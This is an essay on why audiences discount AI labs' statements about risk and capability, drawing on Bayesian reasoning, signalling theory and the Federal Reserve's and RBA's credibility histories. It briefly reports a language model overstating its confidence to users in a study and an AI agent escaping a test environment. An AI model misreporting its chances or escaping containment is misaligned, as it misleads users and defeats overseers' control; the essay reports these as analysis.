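# How audiences come to discount AI labs' public statements about risk and capability

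## What it means to believe or discount a lab's statement

AI labs such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which develop the most capable AI models, regularly make public statements about what their models can do, what harm AI may cause and how they will prevent it. Legislators, investors and ordinary readers have to decide how much of this to believe, usually without being able to look inside the company. A speaker's credibility is how far an audience's beliefs move towards what the speaker says. Discounting a statement means changing one's beliefs less than the statement would warrant if the speaker were known to be honest and competent. Discounting can be sensible or mistaken, and it is hardest to tell which when the speaker knows far more than the audience.

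A recent case shows the difficulty of judging a lab's statement. On 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for laws to slow AI development and disclosed that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. Anthropic would use the time to protect the model's weights (the learned numbers that a thief could copy and run) and to improve its alignment (how well its behaviour fits human intentions and values). Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the delay. Eleven days earlier, Anthropic's shares had begun trading after the largest initial public offering on record, which raised $81 billion, as Ortutay noted in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

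Commenters on LessWrong, a forum with many readers in AI safety, disagreed about the pause described in StanislavKrym's post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026). RogerDearnaley counted it among several costly steps and pointed to the researchers Anthropic was moving from building models to safety work. Archimedes asked whether anybody outside could tell it from "safety-washing". Perhaps Anthropic had just finished pretraining one set of models and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened, as Nolan reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (2026), and closed up 15.9%, according to the Associated Press figure in Semblen's digest of press coverage, *Anthropic delays training of next AI model*.

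The commenters had all read the same statement, but they disagreed about how likely a company would be to publish it if the delay were not genuine.

### Four kinds of statement

Whether anyone can ever settle such a disagreement depends partly on what sort of statement it concerns.

| Kind | Example from late November 2026 | Who can check it | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast | Amodei: with the right choices, the risks of AI can become very small | Anyone, if the forecast names an event and a date | When the date arrives |
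| Warning | Amodei: AI development is on its "most treacherous stretch" | Anyone, but only if the harm occurs | Possibly never |
| Promise about safety | Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model in research to improve later ones | Staff, and outsiders whom the lab lets in | Each time the promise applies |
| Capability result | OpenAI's scores for how well its models predict its own code | Anyone with the model or the test data | At once, given access |

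Amodei's forecast is conditional and has no date, so no event could clearly refute it. Probability forecasts are also hard to refute. RogerDearnaley put Amodei's past estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe at around 15 to 25%, and no single outcome could prove such an estimate wrong. Testing it would require many forecasts from the same person, to see whether events given a 20% chance happen about a fifth of the time.

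Everyone learns that a warning was right if the harm occurs, but a false alarm, a warning after which the event does not happen, is harder to interpret. The danger may never have existed, or people may have heeded the warning and removed it. Outsiders often can't tell which, so a lab that helps prevent a disaster may lose credibility as a result.

Promises are hard to check without access to the lab. An Anthropic engineer could see a breach of the 14-day wait the day it happened, while a member of the public would need a leak. Another commenter, Jacob Young, believed in the delay because he expected someone to blow the whistle if it were a cover for racing ahead. Other promises have conditions that even an employee could not observe. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic will extend the delay if it is not satisfied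 with its progress by January. Anthropic itself judges whether it is satisfied. Amodei also wrote that the company would stop if it ever came to believe that building AI safely was impossible, a condition that depends on what its leaders believe.

A capability result concerns the present, so outsiders don't have to wait to check it, but they may still lack the access to do so. 凤凰网's *Anthropic之后，OpenAI也呼吁给AI发展“踩刹车”* (2026), relaying a TechCrunch report, pointed out that OpenAI's scores measure perplexity, or how well a model predicts text, and come from the company's internal code, which outsiders cannot examine. When GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus were new, Chan's *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?* was already advising readers to be sceptical of labs' claims to have overtaken their rivals.

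Courts and regulators can sometimes check statements that the public cannot. The law firm Cooley (2026) warned companies that new state laws require them to publish AI-specific disclosures, which add to what they already say in securities filings, on earnings calls and on their websites. If these statements conflict, a company can face claims under both the AI laws and securities, fraud or consumer law. This check is slow and limited to what the law covers, but it exposes companies to legal penalties for some lies.

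An audience can also believe one kind of statement from a lab and discount another. Nolan reported that on the day of Anthropic's market debut, more than 100 protesters outside its headquarters demanded a ban on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to build more capable successors. They plainly took the danger seriously, but they did not accept that Anthropic could manage it.

### How far a warning should move a belief

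Bayes' rule is the theorem of probability that fixes how far a belief should move. In words: take all the situations in which the lab would issue the warning, and ask in what share of them the danger is real. In symbols, with D for "the danger is real" and W for "the lab warns":

P(D | W) = [P(W | D) × P(D)] ÷ [P(W | D) × P(D) + P(W | not D) × P(not D)]

P(D), the prior, is the listener's belief that the danger is real before the lab's warning, and P(D | W) is that belief after it. P(W | D) is how often the lab warns when the danger is real, and P(W | not D) is how often it warns when there is none.

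Suppose the chance of a serious danger is 10% before the lab says anything, and the lab warns 90% of the time when the danger is real. In 1,000 such cases, 100 are dangerous and produce 90 warnings. If the lab also warns in 60% of the 900 harmless cases, that adds 540 warnings. Only 90 of the 630 warnings are then right, so a listener who hears one should raise their estimate of the danger from 10% to about 14%. If the lab warns in only 5% of the harmless cases, that adds just 45 warnings, 90 of the 135 are right, and the listener's estimate should rise to about 67%.

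The lab is equally likely to warn of a real danger in both cases. The cases differ only in how often it would warn without one, which listeners usually have to guess. A listener who puts the chance of danger at only 14% is discounting the warning, and this is justified if 60% is a fair estimate of how often the lab gives such false warnings. If the true figure is 5%, the listener is badly underestimating the danger.

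Suppose 100 of 1,000 situations are dangerous, and a lab warns 90% of the time whether or not there is any danger. It gives 90 warnings in dangerous situations and 810 in harmless ones, so 90 of its 900 warnings are right, and a warning leaves belief in danger at exactly 10%. Discounting a warning completely means leaving the prior unchanged in this way. A warning could be evidence of safety only if the lab warned more often in harmless situations than in dangerous ones. Without that, going from "they would say that anyway" to "so there is nothing to worry about" is a common mistake, because it lowers belief below 10% for no reason. Silence can be evidence of safety if it comes from a lab that would normally warn of danger. If a lab warns in 90% of dangerous situations and 5% of harmless ones, its silence should lower belief from 10% to about 1%. Someone who distrusts a lab's warnings altogether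 is still left with a 10% chance of danger, and needs other evidence to revise it.

### Doubts about honesty and doubts about competence

A lab may warn of a danger that does not exist because it gains from the warning or because it has misread its own tests. Both raise P(W | not D), so they have the same effect on the calculation. Suppose a listener thinks there is an 80% chance that the lab is honest and careful, warning 90% of the time when the danger is real and 5% of the time when it is not, and a 20% chance that it warns whatever the facts. A warning then raises the listener's belief in the danger from 10% to about 30%, compared with 67% under full trust. It also raises the listener's suspicion that the lab always warns from 20% to about 65%, because such a lab warns much more often. Even a modest initial doubt therefore makes a warning much less persuasive, and an honest lab can lose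 credibility by issuing one that nobody can check.

The numbers would be the same if the constant warnings came from sincere confusion, but the remedy would be different. Penalties for lying do not help when the speaker believes the warnings. Doubts about competence call for a record of past forecasts or a second opinion from someone able to repeat the tests. Some criticism of Amodei's essay was closer to a doubt about competence. Semblen reports that Andrew Yoon of the group CivAI called the proposed waiting periods "too fast", an objection that does not imply bad faith.

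*The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) mathematically models a listener who doubts both a speaker's honesty and its ability. An AI agent reports how confident it is about a task, and a user decides whether to pay it to try. One report can move the user's beliefs about honesty and ability in opposite directions. If every dishonest agent claims high confidence, an agent that admits low confidence must be honest, but it also looks less able, because able agents face fewer tasks that are too hard for them. When the researchers gave a language model the agent's role and told it its true chances of success, it claimed high confidence on 56% of the tasks it had been told it would probably fail. These reports eliminated 68% of the gains that the user and agent could have made together, and 71% of that loss came from missing information that no user, however sophisticated,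 could recover.

The same mechanism applies to labs, though there is no reason to expect the same percentages, because a chatbot earning fees differs from a company addressing the public. Skilful discounting protects a listener from being fooled, but it cannot recover information the statement failed to convey. The listener at 14% has reasoned correctly and still cannot tell the 90 sound warnings from the 540 empty ones.

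### What makes a statement worth more

A used-car seller who says only that the car runs beautifully is engaging in cheap talk, a statement that requires no sacrifice, cannot be checked and binds nobody. Offering to pay for every repair in the first year is a costly signal, an act or statement that would require too great a sacrifice from a speaker who did not mean it. If the seller lets the buyer's own mechanic inspect the car, the claim becomes a verifiable disclosure, a statement issued with evidence that the audience, or someone it trusts, can check. A seller who volunteers that the gearbox is failing makes a statement against interest, one that hurts the speaker if the audience believes it.

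Labs' statements seldom fit so neatly into one class. Hours after Amodei's essay, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman wrote that they "would rather never build superintelligence" than build it in a way that surrenders human control. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that their post did not give the first limit, a body to check compliance or a consequence for breaking the rules. The post is close to cheap talk, but not purely that, because critics can quote it back at them. Cheap talk can also carry information. In the standard formal model, as Arghal and colleagues summarise it, talk carries less information the further the speaker's aims diverge from the listener's, until it carries none. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, wrote "If only there was someone who could do something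 about it," as though Altman's statements had reached that point.

Anthropic did act, so the issue in its case is the cost of what it did. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, sorts costly signals by when the speaker bears the cost. A speaker can make a public commitment that would be embarrassing to break, give something up at the outset, accept a continuing burden such as regular inspection, or spend money up front on something that may later earn it back. Amodei's announcement includes all four: the public pledge, the lost weeks, the outside evaluators now working inside the company, and the staff moved to alignment and security, whose work may also make a better product.

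But a signal separates sincere labs from insincere ones only if the insincere would lose more by sending it. If Archimedes is right and the six weeks fell in a natural gap, the lab lost nothing by delaying, and a rising share price would give any lab a reason to announce a delay. The share price is weaker evidence than it looks, though, because rumours of an Anthropic breakthrough against encryption had been circulating all weekend, and investors may have been buying because the models seemed powerful. The transfer of more than 100 people, including several of the most senior staff who build the models, is harder to explain as an accident of scheduling. David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI adviser, had pressed for sacrifices of this sort in September, when he told Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down and ask for nothing in return, as Constantin reported in *Trump's former AI czar tells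 Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (2026).

The AI-written solution to the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, is about as clear an example of a verifiable disclosure as a lab can offer, since a mathematician can check the proof without trusting the company. Statements against interest are less clear-cut. OpenAI wrote in a post that it had paused training in September after an AI agent escaped from its test environment. The escape is embarrassing to admit, but the same post also included something to boast of, the pause, which OpenAI said came "at a real competitive cost".

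### Why compare labs with central banks

Central banks, which set short-term interest rates and are responsible for stable prices, are the best-studied speakers with this problem. Their statements work only if people believe them. Firms and workers who trust a promise of low inflation set prices and wages to match, which helps keep inflation low, and economists have built models of when such a promise can hold. Economists also have unusually good data: central banks' statements are public and dated, bond prices react within minutes, surveys record what people expect, and statisticians publish the inflation that follows. Researchers can therefore compare what a bank said with what listeners believed and what happened, but nobody has similar records for AI labs.

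One limit of the comparison is that a central bank has no competitors in the ordinary sense. The Federal Reserve does not lose customers to a rival that breaks its promises. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and OpenAI wants shared rules so that cautious labs do not fall behind. An audience may therefore believe that a lab's leaders are sincere and still discount their promise, because competition could force them to break it.

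A central bank also sells no product, so its recession warnings advertise nothing. But when a lab calls its next model dangerous, it also tells customers and investors that the model is powerful. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) grants, at least for argument's sake, that Amodei's concern was genuine, but notes that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow and was preparing to sell shares on the strength of a market it estimated at $30 trillion.

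## The Federal Reserve's promise to control inflation, 1965 to 1985

In the early 1960s, American investors and business economists trusted the Federal Reserve, the country's central bank, to keep prices nearly stable. By 1980 they expected inflation of 8 or 9% a year for the next decade, whatever Fed officials told them, and only the worst recession since the Second World War changed their minds. In trying to explain those twenty years, economists built their main models of how a speaker loses and regains credibility.

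The Fed works mainly through the federal funds rate, the interest rate at which banks lend to one another overnight. Raising it discourages borrowing and spending, which slows inflation but usually raises unemployment. The Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC), made up of Fed governors and presidents of the regional Fed banks, sets this policy.

### How the Fed lost the public's belief

When inflation climbed to nearly 4% in 1956 and 1957, the Fed's credibility did not suffer. The economists who answered the Livingston survey, a twice-yearly poll, went on forecasting about 1% for the year ahead. Levin and Taylor (2009), in *Falling Behind the Curve*, find that from 1965 the forecasts rose along with inflation, reaching about 4% by 1970. They also estimated from bond yields that the inflation rate investors expected six years ahead was just above 1% until early 1965 and about 4.5% in 1970.

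The Fed fought inflation in these years but kept stopping too soon. Goodfriend and King (2005), in *The Incredible Volcker Disinflation*, describe how the Fed raised the funds rate by three percentage points from December 1968 to mid-1969, to about 9%, and held it there until a recession began. Inflation peaked near 5% in 1970, dipped and came back. In 1973 the Fed raised the rate from about 5% to more than 10% and kept it high through the recession of 1974. Inflation jumped after the oil crisis of autumn 1973, slowed to about 5% in 1976, and then rose again. Levin and Taylor estimate from the Fed's interest-rate decisions that its implicit inflation target rose by about two points in 1970 and by another two in 1976.

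The Fed had no explicit inflation goal, so its most checkable promises concerned the money supply. In 1975, at the request of Congress, it began to announce ranges for money growth. In each year from 1976 to 1978, growth exceeded the top of at least one announced range. A law passed in October 1978 did set a national goal of 3% inflation by 1983 and zero by 1988, but it had an escape clause under which the goal no longer applied if pursuing it would impede the reduction of unemployment.

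The inflation rate that households expected over the next five to ten years rose from 5% in early 1977 to 7.2% in early 1979 and 9.7% in early 1980. People had good reason to discount a Fed official's vow to beat inflation in 1979, because the earlier campaigns had ended too soon and the money targets had failed three years running. Even Paul Volcker, the chairman who brought inflation down, told colleagues in 1981 that there were things "we have stated in our rhetoric but don't always carry through on".

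### Volcker's false start and his second attempt

Volcker became chairman in August 1979, with inflation at 9% and rising. On 6 October the FOMC announced that it would concentrate on controlling the growth of money and let interest rates move much more widely. *The reform of October 1979* (Lindsey, Orphanides and Rasche, 2005) reports that the committee had decided that small, finely tuned rate changes could not reverse people's expectations, and that a new plan had to break dramatically with past practice. Volcker then travelled around the country and found that the first question people asked was "are you going to stick with it?"

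The Fed did not keep interest rates high in 1980. The funds rate had reached 19% by early April, but President Carter had imposed credit controls in March, and consumer spending collapsed. The Fed let the funds rate fall to 9% by July. One governor, Charles Partee, had warned in March that he would hate to explain after a crash that he "was defending our credibility". By October the funds rate and the yield on ten-year government bonds were roughly where they had been eleven months earlier, and inflation was still above 10%. Goodfriend and King think that the public saw the retreat as a repeat of a familiar pattern, and that it made the eventual disinflation (the lasting reduction of inflation) more damaging to the economy.

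The sustained campaign against inflation began in November 1980. The funds rate was back near 19% in December and, apart from a dip in the spring, stayed there until July 1981, when another recession began. This time the FOMC continued the campaign despite the recession. The ten-year yield rose by three percentage points between January and October 1981, to more than 15%, which suggests that bondholders still expected high inflation to return. The table draws on Goodfriend and King, on Levin and Taylor and, for unemployment, on AIER, an American economic research institute.

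| | 1979 | 1980 | 1982 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflation | 9% (August) | over 10% (November) | about 5% (October) |
| Inflation that portfolio managers expected over ten years | 6.8% (spring) | 8.8% (autumn) | about 6.8% (spring) |
| Federal funds rate | 13.25% (November) | nearly 19% (December) | about 9% (October) |
| Ten-year bond yield | 10.5% (November) | over 12% (late in the year) | over 14% (mid-year) |
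| Unemployment | 5.7% (second quarter) | 7.7% (third quarter) | 10.7% (fourth quarter) |

Consumer price inflation, which differs from the measure in the table, peaked at more than 14% in 1980 and averaged 3.5% in the second half of the decade, according to Federal Reserve History's *The Great Inflation*. The standard account, given in the St. Louis Fed's *The Great Inflation* (2012), is that Volcker's painful tightening brought down both inflation and expectations and restored the Fed's credibility. All of this did eventually happen, but inflation fell well before belief in the Fed's promise recovered. Between early 1981 and mid-1982, inflation dropped from over 10% to under 6% while the ten-year yield rose. The yield was still above 10% in the first half of 1983, when inflation was falling toward 4%, and did not reach 7.5% until 1986.

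### Why a promise of low inflation is tempting to break

A central bank that sincerely wants low inflation may still fail to deliver it because of time inconsistency, which arises when it is best to make a promise now but break it later. Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott gave an influential account of this in 1977. Barro and Gordon (1983), in *Rules, Discretion and Reputation in a Model of Monetary Policy*, then asked how far a bank's concern for its reputation could solve the problem.

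If workers and firms agree next year's wages expecting stable prices, unexpected inflation makes labour cheaper, and firms hire more people. It also reduces the real value of the government's debt. Barro and Gordon estimated this reduction for the United States in 1981 at about $10 billion for each unexpected percentage point of inflation. The policymaker in their model has the same preferences as the public, so the temptation to create unexpected inflation does not depend on bad character.

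They write the cost to the bank in each period as

cost = (a/2)π² − b(π − πᵉ)

Here π is inflation and πᵉ is the inflation people expected when they made their plans. The first term is the harm inflation does, which grows faster as inflation rises, and a measures how severe it is. The second term is the benefit of surprise inflation, and b measures its size. As an example, let a = 1 and b = 10, with inflation in percentage points.

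Under discretion, no promise binds the bank, so it takes people's expectations as given and picks the inflation rate that minimizes its loss. Setting the derivative aπ − b to zero gives π = b/a, or 10%. But people can do the same calculation, so they expect 10% and are not surprised. The inflation then does harm without any benefit, and the bank's loss is b²/2a, or 50.

If the bank could bind itself to zero inflation, people would expect zero and the cost would be 0. But once people expect zero, the bank minimizes its cost by choosing 10%. Its cost is then b²/2a − b²/a, or −50, which is 50 lower than if it had kept its promise.

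The loss of trust might hold the bank back. Barro and Gordon assume that after a broken promise people expect 10% inflation for one period and then believe the bank again. Breaking the promise therefore causes the bank an avoidable loss of 50 in the next period. The bank values that loss at only q × 50, where the discount factor q, a number between 0 and 1, measures how much it cares about the next period compared with this one. Because q is less than 1, the 50 it gains today always outweighs the loss, so nobody should believe a promise of zero inflation.

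A more modest promise can work. Call the promised rate π*. Putting it into the cost formula gives

gain from breaking the promise = (a/2)(b/a − π*)²

loss in the next period = q(a/2)[(b/a)² − π*²]

The bank keeps its word if the gain is no larger than the loss. Both sides contain a/2 and the factor (b/a − π*), and cancelling these leaves b/a − π* ≤ q(b/a + π*). Rearranged, the condition is

π* ≥ (b/a)(1 − q)/(1 + q)

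With b/a = 10% and q = 0.8, the lowest inflation the bank can credibly promise is 10 × 0.2/1.8, or about 1.1%. If it promised 1%, it would gain 40.5 by cheating and lose 39.6, so it would cheat. If it promised 2%, it would gain 32 and lose 38.4, so it would keep its word. With q = 0.5, the lowest credible promise is 10 × 0.5/1.5, or about 3.3%.

An impatient speaker can therefore sustain only weak promises, and an audience may be right to believe a bank when it promises 4% inflation and disbelieve it when it promises 1%. An AI lab that fears a rival could overtake it within months may be as impatient as the bank with q = 0.5, because future trust is worth little to a company that expects to fall behind. Barro and Gordon expect q to fall in wartime and b to rise in wars and recessions, so the promises a bank can sustain are weakest in an emergency.

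This is a reputational equilibrium, a stable pattern in which a speaker keeps its word because it would lose more from no longer being believed than it would gain from breaking its word. The weak point is the length of the punishment, which Barro and Gordon assume. If people withheld their trust for two periods, a bank with q = 0.8 would face a loss of 0.8 + 0.64 = 1.44 times the gain from cheating, and it would keep even a promise of zero inflation. (With q = 0.5, no finite number of periods would be enough.) Barro and Gordon admit that they have no satisfactory way of choosing between these possibilities. The model also needs a future without a known end. A bank that is sure to cheat in its last period has no reputation to protect in the period before, so it cheats then too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier period.

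The model also poorly describes what happened around 1980. In the model, people trust the central bank either completely or not at all, and they regain lost trust after a fixed period. Americans lost their trust over fifteen years and took several more to regain it.

### Learning which kind of bank is speaking

People's belief in the bank's promises can change gradually if they do not know whether it will always keep them or will keep them only while that serves its interests. *Inflation and Reputation* (Backus and Driffill, 1984) and *Reputation in a Model of Monetary Policy with Incomplete Information* (Barro, 1986) model this uncertainty. In Barro's model, a committed bank always delivers zero inflation. An uncommitted bank would like to surprise people with inflation, but it may imitate the committed bank for a while because a good reputation makes a later surprise more valuable.

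Imagine 100 banks, of which 20 are committed, so that the public begins with a 20% belief that any one of them is. Suppose that an uncommitted bank imitates half the time. After one period of low inflation, all 20 committed banks and 40 of the 80 uncommitted ones still have clean records, and belief in a bank with a clean record rises to 20 out of 60, or 33%. After a second period, 20 of each remain and belief is 50%. After a third it is 20 out of 30, or 67%. This is Bayes' rule again: if α is the current belief and p is the imitation rate, a good period raises belief to

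α ÷ [α + (1 − α)p]

A committed bank would never clearly break its promise, so one clear breach reduces belief in the bank's commitment to zero, erasing the 47-point gain from three good periods. If uncommitted banks imitated committed ones 90% of the time, three good periods would raise belief only to about 26%, because good behaviour would do little to distinguish the two types.

The fixed imitation rate is a simplification. In Barro's model, the uncommitted bank chooses when to imitate a committed one. It becomes less likely to do so as its term in office runs out, and in the last period it always inflates. As periods without inflation accumulate, people become more confident that the bank is committed, but they also know that an uncommitted bank still in office is now more likely to inflate. In Barro's worked example, these two effects cancel exactly once there is some chance that an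 uncommitted bank will inflate, so expected inflation stays the same while the bank's reputation rises. With b/a = 10% and an interest rate of 10% per period, people keep expecting 4.5% inflation from a bank that delivers zero every time.

Real breaches are seldom clear either, because oil prices and harvests also move inflation. *Credibility Dynamics and Disinflation Plans* (Kostadinov and Roldán, 2020) adds this kind of noise to the model. People can never be certain that the bank broke its word, so a bad result lowers their belief that it is committed without eliminating it. Suppose a committed bank would aim for 3% inflation and an uncommitted one for 5%, and that inflation typically misses the target by 1.2 points. If inflation comes in at 5%, someone who thought there was a 50% chance that the bank was committed should lower that to about 20%.

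Kostadinov and Roldán also find that the best plan for a central bank whose promises are doubted starts with fairly high inflation and lowers it step by step. This plan is easier to keep than a promise of immediate stability, because the lower targets still to come give the bank a reason to protect its reputation. It commits the bank to a falling path for inflation itself, unlike the Fed's failed gradualism in the 1970s, when the Fed moved interest rates cautiously and then reversed them.

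### What forecasts from 1969 to 2005 reveal

The Survey of Professional Forecasters has asked economists for inflation forecasts every quarter since late 1968. The economists kept predicting too little inflation until about 1980 and too much afterwards. King and Lu (2021), in *The Rise, Fall and Stabilization of U.S. Inflation*, point out that people would make this pattern of errors if they were gradually learning whether a central bank was committed to controlling inflation. They would trust an uncommitted bank for too long and, after that experience, be slow to trust a committed one.

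To test the idea, King and Lu built a model in which both types of bank announce the same plan. The committed bank carries it out, while the uncommitted one chooses whatever inflation suits it each quarter. People see only the resulting inflation, with random noise. Their forecasts for the next quarter depend heavily on temporary shocks, such as a jump in oil prices, while their forecasts for three quarters ahead depend more on the bank's reputation, which is how likely they think it is to be committed. By comparing the two forecasts, King and Lu estimated the Fed's reputation in every quarter and worked out how much inflation each type of bank would have aimed for. They did not use actual inflation in these steps, so that they could later compare it with the model's results.

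Before 1981, inflation averaged 0.13 percentage points above what the uncommitted bank would have chosen and 1.5 points above what the committed bank would have chosen. From the start of 1981, it was on average within 0.02 points of the committed bank's choice and one point below the uncommitted bank's. The Fed's estimated reputation fell from 0.7 in 1968 to 0.1 at the start of 1981, then recovered to more than 0.9 by 2005.

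In the model, disbelief can also make a promise harder to keep. If firms expect high inflation, a bank that holds inflation down causes a deeper recession, so an uncommitted bank allows most of the inflation they expect. In King and Lu's version, the bank would aim only half a percentage point above its target if people trusted it, but it ends up about eight points above when they do not trust it at all. King and Lu chose their numbers to produce a rise of that size, so the result illustrates the mechanism but is not evidence for it.

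In a later version of the work, *Evolving Reputation for Commitment*, King and Lu (2025) examined how much it mattered that Volcker's Fed was trying to change people's minds. In their main model, a committed central bank with a bad reputation deliberately aims for lower inflation than it otherwise would, two to three points below an uncommitted bank's choice in 1981 and 1982. This signals its commitment, because an uncommitted bank would not accept such a deep recession. Its reputation rises from below 0.1 to over 0.4 by the end of the recession. When King and Lu instead modeled an equally committed bank that ignored how its actions affected people's beliefs, inflation fell much more slowly and reputation stayed around 0.2 for years.

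Forecasters follow inflation closely, so a model built from their forecasts was bound to follow it too. King and Lu reply that their estimates fit actual inflation somewhat better than the forecasts do (an average squared error of 1.32 against 1.58). But the estimates also draw on forecasts made in later years, which nobody had at the time. The break at the start of 1981 is also hard to explain if type is a person's character, because Volcker had been chairman since August 1979 and his character should not have changed in the middle of his term. But King and Lu use "policymaker" to include the politicians who influence the Fed, and Ronald Reagan took office in January 1981, with strong public support for the Fed's campaign.

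### Other explanations of the disinflation

That timing fits a political explanation at least as well. *Political Constraints on Monetary Policy During the Great Inflation* uses FOMC records and Fed chairmen's speeches to argue that the Fed could bring inflation down only after 1979, when politicians let it risk a recession. Events in the 1970s offer some support. The Carter administration thought that fighting inflation with high interest rates cost too many jobs, and in December 1977 Carter replaced the Fed's chairman, Arthur Burns, who had warned against stimulating the economy. On this account, listeners were right to discount the Fed's promises even if they thought it was sincere, because it was not free to keep them.

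The Fed may simply have misunderstood the economy. Primiceri (2006), in *Why Inflation Rose and Fell*, attributes the episode to policymakers' changing beliefs about how the economy worked, and reports that a model of those beliefs fits post-war inflation and unemployment remarkably well. This explanation casts doubt on the Fed's competence rather than its honesty. Official estimates at the time were poor. In 1975 they put output about 15% below the economy's capacity, close to the scale of the Great Depression, while a simple statistical method applied to the same period's data gives about 6%. However, Levin and Taylor think policymakers had stopped taking the official figures seriously by then.

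In Barro and Gordon's model, inflation rises when the natural rate of unemployment (the level that persists without monetary surprises) goes up, because surprises then become more valuable. Levin and Taylor found that inflation and expectations moved at the wrong times for this to explain the 1970s. The economist Alan Blinder doubts that central bankers felt much temptation to create surprises. King and Lu's model is compatible with both objections because it does not need a changing natural rate and starts from a temptation of only half a point.

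The oil shocks of 1973 and 1979 raised inflation temporarily, but they cannot easily explain a rise in inflation expectations that began in 1965 and lasted fifteen years.

These explanations are largely compatible. A Fed that misread the economy or gave way to presidents would have left the same record of abandoned campaigns as one that never meant to finish them, and the public could judge it only by that record. King and Lu's results are good evidence that people learned from the record slowly and sensibly. They are much weaker evidence about why the Fed behaved as it did, because King and Lu compared their two types only with each other, not with a bank that was sincere but mistaken.

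### The cost of being doubted while telling the truth

From late 1980 the Fed intended to keep its promise to control inflation, but the economy suffered because few people believed it. Firms set prices with next year's costs in mind. If they expect the Fed to give up, they keep raising prices, and the Fed can hold inflation down only by reducing demand.

King and Lu estimate that output 3% below capacity lowers inflation by about one point. Suppose the bank has brought inflation to 4% and will keep it there, but firms see a 20% chance that it will jump back to 10%. Firms then expect 5.2% on average, so the bank has to keep output about 3.6% below capacity to hold inflation at 4%. If firms believed the bank completely, it could hold inflation at 4% with no loss of output. Backus and Driffill had shown that this kind of doubt can cause a recession even if firms are free to change their prices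 at any moment.

Barro's model gives a bleaker figure. In the example where people expect 4.5% inflation and the committed bank delivers zero, the bank's loss is b × 4.5, or 45 per period with the earlier numbers, compared with 50 for a bank that made no promises. While people doubt the bank, keeping its promise reduces its loss by only a tenth, and the rest of the benefit goes to whoever runs the bank once people are convinced.

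Goodfriend and King applied similar reasoning to the actual disinflation. In their model, inflation falls from 10% to 4% over ten quarters. The public gives the plan no chance of success in the first year and gains confidence only gradually over the next three. Output reaches its lowest point after two years and is still below capacity when inflation stops falling. This roughly matches the recession of 1981 and 1982, but Goodfriend and King set the path of public confidence themselves and attributed the whole loss of output to it.

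Economists disagree about whether the output lost in the Volcker disinflation was large or small. It came to about 20% of one year's output. The leading estimates, which Arthur Okun surveyed in 1978, implied that a six-point fall in inflation would mean losing between 36 and 108%. Many economists therefore credit Volcker's credibility with keeping the loss small, while Goodfriend and King hold that his lack of credibility made it large. The two sides compare the loss with different predictions. It was much smaller than the estimates in Okun's survey, but much larger than the very small loss that some theorists had expected if people believed the Fed. An essay from the Richmond Fed describes these theorists' argument that credibility would greatly reduce the loss from bringing inflation down. If people only partly believed the Fed's promise, the loss would fall between the two predictions.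 Bond yields stayed high in 1981 and 1982, which suggests that belief was still weak when output was falling fastest.

The FOMC's members watched those yields for signs that investors believed the Fed, and transcripts of their meetings show that they thought the public's scepticism understandable given the Fed's record. They could not talk investors out of it. In December 1981 Volcker told the committee that the Fed had to convince people it had a hold on inflation, and that this might mean being too tight for a while. By the end of 1982 unemployment was at 10.7%, and home builders were mailing lengths of timber to the Fed's headquarters to plead for cheaper credit. If Goodfriend and King are right, many people lost their jobs because Volcker's predecessors had failed to keep their promises and because he had himself retreated in 1980.

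## Interest-rate guidance in 2020 to 2022 and forecasts heard as promises

In 1980 investors doubted that the Fed would keep interest rates high. When the pandemic began in 2020, central banks cut rates almost to zero and wanted people to believe that they would stay low. The banks had little room to cut further, but a family fixing its mortgage or a company borrowing for three years also cares about future rates. Central banks therefore turned to forward guidance, public statements about the rates they expect or intend to set. The Reserve Bank of Australia (RBA) relied on it heavily, and its governor later apologised.

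### "2024 at the earliest"

The Reserve Bank of Australia (RBA) controls the cash rate, the interest rate at which Australian banks lend to one another overnight. The *Review of the RBA's Approach to Forward Guidance*, completed in November 2022, describes how the bank changed the wording of its guidance.

| Date | What the bank said about timing | Conditions for a rise |
|---|---|---|
| March 2020 | The rate will stay low "for some years, but not forever" | Progress towards full employment, and confidence that inflation will stay between 2 and 3% |
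| November 2020 | No rise expected "for at least three years" | Actual inflation "sustainably" in that range, which will take much faster wage growth |
| February 2021 | Not "until 2024 at the earliest" | The same |
| July 2021 | Not before 2024 in the bank's "central scenario" | The same |
| November 2021 | 2024 is still possible, but so is an earlier rise | The same |

The RBA raised the rate by a quarter of a point on 3 May 2022, twenty months before 2024, and by another half point in June. Variable-rate mortgages are unusually common in Australia, so borrowers soon felt the increases. In November the governor, Philip Lowe, apologised to people who had taken out mortgages because of the guidance (Inquirer Business, *Australia's top central banker apologizes for past rate guidance*, 2022). According to the NZ Herald, he told senators that "people did not hear the caveats" and called this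 "a failure on our part". AFR's *Lowe apologises for interest rate guidance* (2022) describes criticism from across the political spectrum, and a media digest the RBA compiled for its staff that week lists a newspaper headline about calls for Lowe to resign.

Lowe and his deputy did give caveats. In February 2021 a journalist asked Lowe whether a "3 to 4 year pledge" was too good to be true, and he answered, "I haven't pledged anything." In May his deputy said that interest rates would depend on the state of the economy, not the calendar.

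### Why listeners dropped the conditions

A date is easier to remember than a set of economic conditions, and the RBA repeated the date for most of a year. The conditions were also hard to follow, because nobody outside the bank could say exactly when inflation was "sustainably" in the range. When Lowe mentioned that wages would probably have to grow by more than 3% a year, many commentators concluded that the bank had a wages target.

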